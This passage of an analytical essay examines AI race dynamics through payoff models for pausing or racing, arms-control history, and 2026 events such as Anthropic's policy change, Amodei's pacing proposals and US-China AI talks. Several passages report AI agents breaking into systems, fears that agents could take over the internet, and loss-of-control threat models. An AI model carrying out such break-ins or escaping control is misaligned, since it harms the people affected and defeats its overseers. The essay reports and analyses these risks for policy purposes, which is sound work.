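With *D* = 9*W* and *r* = 1, stopping alone is worthwhile when *q* is above 11%, barely more than the 10% at which mutual restraint becomes stable. With *r* = 0.5 the threshold is 22%, and if *r* is below one ninth, stopping alone is never worthwhile. So a person who expects an aligned superintelligence to protect everyone from later ones will see little point in stopping alone, but it may seem very worthwhile to a person who expects many powerful systems, each able to cause a catastrophe.

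The threshold would be higher if the two systems tended to fail together. Rival AI developers use similar training methods, so a flaw in one company's system may well also be in the other's. If the first system has already caused a disaster, the second cannot make the outcome worse.

The post also assumes that both sides are equally careful. Suppose the rival's system has a 10% chance of getting out of control and the builder's own has a 30% chance. With *W* = 10 and *D* = 90, the builder gets −19 on average if it stays in the race and −18 if it stops. In this example, stopping is better for the builder whenever its own risk is above 28%. So even if only the first system matters, a sufficiently reckless developer should stop for its own sake and let the more careful one win.

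By the same arithmetic, a careful developer has a strong reason to race. If its own risk is 10% and its rival's is 30%, it gets −17 by staying in and −34 by stopping. This is one of the most common arguments for building frontier AI despite being afraid of it. The argument holds only if the developer is right about who is more careful. Few companies believe that they are the reckless one, and a developer that is wrong about this will race hardest just when it ought to stop.

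### A pause that leaves a chance of winning

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a country should pause even though its rival races. Unlike the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, its model allows an uncontrolled system to be worse than total defeat. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Most of the team are philosophers, and two of them have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

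Each country either pauses or races. The model has these quantities:

- *s* is the chance that a racing country's system is safe if it wins. The paper uses 0.85, a 15% risk that it bases on surveys of experts. A country that pauses has *s* = 1.
- *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of an uncontrolled system, measured against the value of a safe win.
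- Δ is the leading country's head start in capability.
- σ measures how loosely capability determines who wins.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races while its rival pauses effectively adds 1 − *s*, or 0.15, to its own head start. Dividing this by σ gives the boost, *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

Now suppose that the rival races. Losing to it is worth *L* = *s*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*)*C*, since its system may or may not be safe. If the country races too, it wins with probability *P*, and a win is worth *sW* more than a loss. Racing is therefore worth *L* + *PsW*. If it pauses, it wins with a smaller probability, *P*′, but a win is then perfectly safe and worth 1. Pausing is worth *L* + *P*′(1 − *L*). So pausing is at least as good when

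*P*′(1 − *L*) ≥ *PsW*

The ratio *P*/*P*′ equals *P* + (1 − *P*)e^*B*. Substituting this and the expression for *L* gives

*C* ≥ (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

(The paper's printed derivation has an error in an intermediate step, but the final formula is correct.) If the rival also pauses, similar steps give a lower threshold:

*C* ≥ (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

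For two equal countries with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2, the boost is 0.75, e^0.75 is about 2.117 and *P* is one half. The first formula then gives (0.85/0.15) × 1.117 × 0.5 − 1, or about 2.2. The table shows the smallest *C* at which a country should pause, with a head start of 0.2 wherever one country leads:

| σ | Country's position | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Ahead | 0 | 0.7 |
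| 0.2 | Level | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | Behind | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | Ahead | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | Level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two evenly matched countries with σ = 0.2 would race if *C* were below 0.76. Between 0.76 and 2.2, they would be in a trust dilemma. Above 2.2, each would pause whatever the other did, as in a harmony game. Premise 4 holds when *C* is above 2.2.

A side loses much less by pausing when it is ahead. With σ = 0.2 and *C* = 1, the leader should pause even if the laggard races, and the laggard should race even if the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion because the laggard exploits the leader's caution.

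A smaller winner's advantage also makes pausing easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for evenly matched countries facing a racing rival drops from 2.2 to 1.2 when σ is 0.2, and from 8.9 to 5.9 when σ is 0.1.

### Why the two models disagree

The two models' thresholds use different scales, but one can be converted into the other. In the post's example, winning is worth 10, losing −10 and doom −90. Doom is 80 below losing and winning is 20 above it, so *C* is 80/20 = 4. Under Roussel and colleagues' formula, two level countries with *C* = 4 and σ = 0.2 should each pause whatever the other does, but in the post's model each should build if the other does.

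The post and Roussel and colleagues' model disagree because they define a pause differently. In the post, a side that holds back can never win. In the model, a country that pauses against a racing rival of equal ability still wins 32% of the time when σ is 0.2, and 18% of the time when σ is 0.1. If it wins, its system is certain to be safe. If a pausing country could never win, pausing would be worth *L* and racing *L* + *PsW*, so racing would always be better, as in the post.

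The word "moratorium" fits the model poorly, because one of the two countries always builds superintelligence in the end, even when both pause. The paper's "pause" is closer to careful development, or to a delay short enough that the country may still finish first. OpenAI's two-week pause fits that description, but a ban on superintelligence does not. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula someone always succeeds. In practice σ measures how much luck affects the race, and a side that slows down does better when luck matters more.

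In the model, 1 − *s* is both the risk of racing and the head start that racing provides, so raising the risk from 15% to 30% also makes racing faster. For level countries with σ = 0.2, the threshold for pausing when the rival pauses falls from 0.76 to 0.3, but the threshold for pausing when the rival races rises from 2.2 to 3.1. A more dangerous race therefore makes an agreement easier to keep but makes it harder to stop alone. This would not hold if taking more risk did not make racing faster.

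Neither model fully describes the real choice. A company that delays an AI model for a month usually keeps some chance of leading, as Roussel and colleagues assume. A company that finds a fault nobody can repair, and keeps its promise to wait, is closer to the builder in the post, which never builds. The case for a company restraining itself alone is therefore strongest for short delays and weakest for indefinite ones.

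### How much winning is worth

The case for racing depends heavily on *W*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs that case as four assumptions: human-level AI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else; national security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other country is already racing for it, or probably will.

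Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts all four and expects the advantage to arrive quickly, through an "intelligence explosion" in which AI speeds up its own improvement. To support his doubts about an AI treaty, he asks how well treaties have worked on climate, which he considers a far easier problem. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, writes that a unilateral moratorium would hand China "an enormous advantage". As evidence of China's intentions, he cites the Alibaba chief executive's announced plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

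Katzke and Futerman reply that this argument undermines itself. A lead in AI would be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly, because in a slow race rivals could catch up or interfere. A quick jump would also leave developers little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. Loss of control is therefore most likely in the same scenarios where winning matters most.

Scott Alexander made much the same argument before GPT-5 in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He points out that nobody "won" electricity or the car in a way that changed the balance of power, and that a country two years behind in ordinary AI would have slightly worse AI. He thinks a race has a real winner only if AI improves itself almost overnight, which would leave no time to correct its faults. He accuses some people of inconsistency because they treat AI as an ordinary technology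 when discussing alignment but as a winner-take-all race when discussing delay.

This is a good reply to someone who uses the race to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to stop alone. In the post's model, a side facing a rival that builds gains (1 − *q*)*W* by building too, where *W* is the prize and *q* is the chance of losing control. If a fast jump raises *W* from 1 to 10 and *q* from 1% to 20%, that gain grows from about 1 to 8. The larger prize outweighs the added danger unless a loss of control becomes almost certain. Katzke and Futerman recommend an agreement, which fits this result.

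They also give an example in which a country might race even though its rival may not. If the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if America does not, then America should build, provided Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control. The answer can change if losing control is *k* times as bad as Chinese dominance and a Chinese system would also escape control a tenth of the time. Measured in units of the harm from Chinese dominance, the expected harm is then 0.1*k* from building and 0.02*k* + 0.18 from waiting. Waiting is better once *k* exceeds 2.25, a condition that is easily met if losing control could mean extinction. Including any benefit from winning would raise that threshold.

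Two of the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe fall mainly on the country that races, so it could reduce them by stopping alone. The first is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's data centers or chip plants while it still can. They argue that good secrecy would increase this danger, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack. The second is that whoever controls the system at home, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, could escape democratic checks.

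In the post's example, building alongside the rival is worth 8 more than stopping, before counting these risks. If building also added nine percentage points to the chance of a war as bad as doom, its expected value would fall by 0.09 × 90 = 8.1, and stopping alone would be slightly better. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that risk, which depends on whether the rival believes that a country has really stopped.

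Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning an AI race would bring a decisive advantage. They suggest that this may require being many generations of AI ahead, since a rival only slightly behind might still defend itself. Such a lead would be hard to keep when rivals can train their own models on the answers of the leader's model, steal the model outright or sabotage data centers. An intelligence explosion could produce a large lead quickly, but they argue that it would also raise the risk that nobody remains in control to use that lead.

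They also think racing makes safety research less useful. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. And there is little point in discovering that a model is dangerous if competition prevents the developer from stopping. But they acknowledge that alignment researchers may need access to advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants. That would favor staying near the frontier, though not necessarily reaching each new level first.

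Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their arguments with a payoff table. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the prize is doubtful. A country whose rival refrains is then indifferent between racing and refraining, but a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by refraining. The numbers only rank the outcomes. The two philosophers decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens, a situation they consider unrealistic.

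*W* can also differ between the people running a race and the people they represent. According to TIME, most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a lot. A company that uses its own *W* to justify the risk will accept a much higher chance of disaster than a government that counts everyone's losses.

### When the rival reacts

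In the models so far, both sides choose at the same moment, so neither can influence the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing makes a rival more likely to race, because the rival becomes convinced that it must keep up and that an agreement is hopeless. In mid-2025 they did not think that the United States and China were in a real race yet, citing low government investment in frontier systems and the free movement of talent. They warned that a country could start the race by assuming that it had already begun.

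Stopping first can be the better choice if the rival reacts to what the builder does. In the post's example with a 20% chance of losing control, building is worth −18 if the rival is sure to build when the builder does. Stopping first is worth 0 if the rival follows and −26 if it doesn't, so stopping is better if the chance that the rival follows is above 31%. If the risk of losing control were only 10%, that chance would have to be above 50%.

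If the risk is 20%, a rival with the same payoffs has a reason to follow the builder in stopping, because it would be trading a gamble worth −10 for a certain 0. At 5% it has no such reason, and a builder that stopped first would be relying on the rival's generosity. Leading by example therefore works only if the rival also believes the risk is high and has some way to check that the builder has really stopped.

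A longer race gives both sides more chances to react. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries invest round after round until human-level AI arrives, and in each round the countries also earn something from the AI they already have. In the earlier example, accelerating alone was worth 12 but caused a shared loss of 10, for a net gain of 2. If human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given round, normal development is stable as long as it earns at least 0.22 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it has to earn at least 2 more. Cooperation becomes harder as human-level AI gets closer, because the countries can expect fewer rounds of earnings from existing AI.

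Normal development would earn more than accelerating only if customers rewarded care, and they seem to reward it mainly when it prevents faults they would notice. A country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival breaks an agreement. When the finish is far off, that threat works if both countries earn more from AI when neither accelerates than when both do. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate along the way and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

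A country that stops can also try to stop its rival. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. If the threat worked, the rival would gain no advantage from racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could gain some time but probably would not last long, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge, visible data centers unnecessary. They also fear that a mistaken belief about what is happening inside a data center could start a war. This kind of deterrence is a form of arms control, even if the state enforcing it has stopped building.

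### Pausing only when ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company considers necessary as its models become more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

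A company with a lead loses less by pausing, since one that is six months ahead can spend three of them on repairs and still be first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with σ = 0.2, the leader should pause against a racing rival once *C* exceeds 0.7, but the laggard only once it exceeds 3.6. Anthropic's condition follows the same pattern. But a reactor's owner wants containment whether or not a competitor is ahead, so the new policy moves from the reliability framing toward arms control.

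The decision to pause also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. In the same model, a company that puts *C* at 4, as the post's figures imply, should pause even when it is behind. A company that will pause only when ahead must therefore think that a catastrophe would be less bad than that, that slowing down would leave it almost no chance of winning, or that its rivals are more reckless, in which case falling behind would raise the risk for everyone. Anthropic has since been more cautious than the condition suggests. In the spring and summer of 2026 it froze or paused parts of its training to repair faults, although most of its work continued and OpenAI was also holding back for part of that time.

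A policy of pausing only with a significant lead restrains companies least when they are close together. If two evenly matched developers both follow it, both will keep going after finding a dangerous fault, even if each would gladly stop if the other did.

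## Wanting a rival's system to be safe

A developer that would lose too much by stopping alone can still try to make its rival's system less dangerous. Suppose again that two builders' projects each have an independent 10% chance of disastrous failure, and that one builder gives the other a method that halves the other's chance.

| Whose failure hurts a builder | Risk it removes by stopping alone | Risk it removes by giving the method |
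|---|---|---|
| Only its own (bridges) | 10 points | 0 points |
| Anyone's (reactors) | 9 points | 4.5 points |
| Only the first system's (superintelligence, on some views) | 0 points | 2.5 points |

In the last row each builder is equally likely to finish first, so halving one builder's risk lowers the overall risk from 10% to 7.5%. Someone who sees no point in stopping alone, because they think the first superintelligence will decide everything, still has a reason to improve the rival's safety.

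No state wants a rival's missiles to become more accurate. Accurate missiles can destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so each improvement makes a surprise attack more tempting. But the same state would be glad if the rival's missiles became less likely to launch by accident. An AI agent's skill at breaking into computers is like missile accuracy, and its habit of staying within its task is like protection against accidental launch. Developers often improve both with the same training, which makes it harder to separate the two kinds of improvement in AI than in missiles.

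### What arms control meant in 1961

The founders of arms control had a wider idea of it than the arms-control framing suggests. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the most widely used definition in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes. They described arms control as an enlargement of military strategy, based on recognizing that a state and its potential enemy share "strong elements of mutual interest" in avoiding an unwanted war, making the competition cheaper and less risky, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. A state can pursue all three without giving up an advantage.

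Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, wrote in the same period that both sides should strive for retaliatory forces that the other could not destroy. In his view, a state gains when its rival better protects its own missiles, because a rival that doesn't fear losing them has less reason to fire first.

Writers disagreed about whether unilateral steps count as arms control. Robert Bowie, quoted on Arms Control Wonk, had in mind agreements among several powers. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron", though it allows that a state may disarm somewhat to prompt a response. The political science article *Arms Races and Cooperation* counts unilateral action, along with tacit bargaining and negotiation, among the ways to reduce an arms race. Schelling and Halperin's definition requires a shared interest but not a signed agreement, so it can include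 unilateral steps.

Some unilateral steps to limit nuclear weapons have worked. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts about a week later. Bush acted partly because the Soviet Union was falling apart and might lose control of its own weapons.

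### An agreement about accidents

On September 30, 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war. It deals almost entirely with failures. Each side promised to:

- maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, as it thought necessary;
- tell the other immediately about an unexplained incident that might lead to a detonation and a risk of war, and try to make the weapon harmless;
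- tell the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or interference, that could create such a risk;
- announce in advance any planned missile launch that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

Because neither side gave up a weapon, some analysts preferred to call the agreement a confidence-building measure. It also gave neither side a right to inspect the other. Inspections weren't needed because these parts of the rivalry came close to a harmony game, in which a state that broke its promises would mostly hurt itself. A government that neglected its safeguards would risk an explosion on its own bases, and one that kept quiet about an accidental launch would invite retaliation.

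### Sharing the idea of a lock

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, some of which were within reach of allied troops. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech. Soviet planners were part of his intended audience, because a Soviet weapon that a rogue officer could not fire would be safer for Americans too. McNaughton explained what the locks were for, but the government kept the circuits secret, since details might have helped a thief defeat a lock or revealed part of the weapon's design.

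The United States was less forthcoming with China in the 1990s and Pakistan after 2001, declining to give them the locks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares such decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that the technology mattered as well as the politics. A rival's engineers can use a general description of a simple device. But later locks were part of the warhead's electronics, so helping a rival install one could have meant engineers from both countries discussing how the warhead worked. That requires trust and puts both sides' secrets at risk.

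The recipient may also refuse safety technology from a rival. Pakistani officials worried that American locks for their nuclear weapons would contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons. The United States spent roughly $100 million on other help, including training and detection equipment. A Chinese AI developer might be just as wary of safety software from an American one.

### Help for Soviet-designed reactors

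Western engineers had fewer secrets to protect when they worked on Soviet-designed power reactors. The American program eventually covered 65 operating reactors at 21 plants. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Program Overview* identifies isolation as the most significant cause of the reactors' safety problems. Operators, designers and regulators in the closed Soviet system could not exchange information with other countries and had little contact even with their counterparts in allied ones. The new governments had invested millions of dollars in safety but could not afford to address many of the remaining risks.

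The help included training simulators, emergency procedures and fire protection, none of which is useful for building a better bomb. Two Russian plants with unusual reactors requested American collaboration in 1996, and Kazakhstan did the same a year later for a reactor at Aktau. Western contractors feared lawsuits if a reactor they had worked on later failed, and wanted the local government to accept liability first, much as American utilities had wanted in 1957.

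Most of this work began after the Cold War, so it is weaker evidence of what active rivals will do. But in 1989, while the Soviet Union still existed, reactor operators from both blocs met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members visit one another's plants and share incident reports. Chernobyl had spread fallout across Europe and damaged public support for nuclear power far beyond the Soviet Union.

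Repairs worked against the donors' aim of closing the oldest reactors, because a safer reactor was easier to keep running. Lithuania shut its two RBMK reactors, the Chernobyl type, only at the end of 2004 and the end of 2009. It did so because the European Union had made closure a condition of membership.

### When a safer rival moves faster

A safety method can prolong a rival's program, and it can also start a race. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of which behavior was better. They presented it partly as a step toward safety, since it let people teach a goal they could not write down. OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, and its rivals trained their own models the same way. The method made the models safer and also started a commercial race.

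An AI agent's obedience also has military value, because a general who trusts the agent to stay within its orders will give it more to do, including choosing targets. The weapon locks similarly made it easier to leave American warheads near allied troops.

Whether a builder should still share depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose a builder's method keeps its chance of losing control at 10%, while the rival's chance is 20%. As in the earlier example, winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10 and a loss of control is worth −90 to both sides. If each side is equally likely to win, the race is worth −13 to the builder. If the builder shares the method, the rival's risk also falls to 10% and the race is worth −9. If the method also makes the rival faster, sharing is still better unless it raises the rival's chance of winning above 72%.

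With risks of 2.5% and 5% instead, that limit falls to 55%. A small gain in the rival's speed would then make sharing a mistake. Two advisers could therefore agree on what a method does and still disagree about sharing it.

### What AI developers can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side a chance to do harm. It concludes that research on shared protocols and on ways to verify what AI developers are doing may be suitable for cooperation.

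Their criteria separate activities that people often lump together as safety. A test of whether a model resists being switched off reveals little sensitive information. A test of whether it can help design a pathogen may have to include some of the dangerous knowledge, so its designers might share the scores and the procedure but not the questions. Training methods are harder still to share, because a method that keeps an agent on task for a month makes the agent more useful for almost anything. Ding's point about the locks also applies here. A developer can publish a test and leave others to run it, but others may be able to use a training method only if they have details of the developer's own models.

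Accident reports may be the easiest thing to share. The Hugging Face account that led Anthropic to discover its own break-ins embarrassed OpenAI somewhat and possibly exposed it to legal risk, but it did not show Anthropic how to build a stronger model. The two companies had no agreement to exchange such reports.

### Why inspection comes back

Giving a rival a safety method doesn't show whether the rival uses it. This hardly matters for weapon locks, because the rival wants to control its own weapons anyway, but it matters a good deal in a trust dilemma, where neither side will give up months of progress unless it believes the other is doing the same.

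Katzke and Futerman therefore recommend a verification regime, a set of ways to check that states are keeping an agreement not to build superintelligence. They expect it to be feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy, conditions under which they say verification has worked in the past. That separation was more plausible when they wrote in December 2024. The companies now closest to superintelligence are pursuing it by improving commercial products, and they use the same kinds of chips and data centers for both.

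Inspection does not have to be perfect, however. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of losing control, a side does better by holding back if it is more than 44% sure that its rival will too. Suppose that it starts out only 30% sure. An inspection that would catch a cheating rival 80% of the time then finds nothing. The side's confidence rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 68%

which is enough. An inspection that would catch a cheat only half the time would also be enough, since it would raise confidence to 46%.

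In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring that is close enough to reveal cheating can also reveal information that weakens the monitored state. An inspector who can tell what a training run is for, for example, might also learn how to copy it. This makes verification a promising subject for joint research. A tool that proves a data center is not training a large model would not improve anyone's model, and each side would have to understand the tool to trust it.

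### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew on both framings in one proposal in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though not halt training. His reasons are the break-in at Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those, could take over the entire internet. He proposes three steps:

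- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this raises legal difficulties and needs government support.
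- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to giving the evaluators access without waiting for anyone else. A company that wants to know whether its own safeguards work has a reason to let outsiders check them, whatever its rivals do. But Amodei also calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compares it to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The same evaluators could later tell OpenAI whether Anthropic was keeping an agreement.

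Limits on pace are different because no company can guarantee itself the extra time Amodei wants "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he backs limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. This is the usual condition for arms control, with the added requirement that one side keep its lead.

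Altman pledged to match the unilateral step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Trump rejected the slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The chip limits made this an easy accusation, since Amodei was asking China to trust a plan meant to keep it behind.

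In November Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also expects one company's safety practices to spread, because Anthropic publishes techniques that others can copy and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice.

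Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting trick but doubts the wider strategy. Anthropic can do the most to raise rivals' standards when it leads, but leading also encourages them to race toward superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so in his view rivals that copied them would still be unsafe. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

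### Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, two weeks after Amodei's first essay, China and the United States set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

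The channel resembles the 1971 agreement. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure while neither government could assure the other that no attack was under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* relays his example and the investor Stephen Wu's question about whether the text defines an incident. Wu wondered if a stolen model or a market crash would count. The 1971 agreement named the events that required a warning.

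A government can also report only what it knows, and in 2026 AI companies often discovered or disclosed their agents' break-ins months late. A hotline between governments will do little in such cases unless companies detect break-ins quickly and report them to their governments.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had to work together to reduce risks while still competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This fits Bucknall and colleagues' advice about shared protocols, and a government can explain how it tests models without revealing how its companies build them.

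After Trump and Xi met, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says more generally that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The agreement is also hard to verify, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is still involved.

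Meanwhile, the United States kept trying to hold China back. On November 16, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in that lead made him more willing to talk, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In early December it was still unclear whether the incident channel was working.
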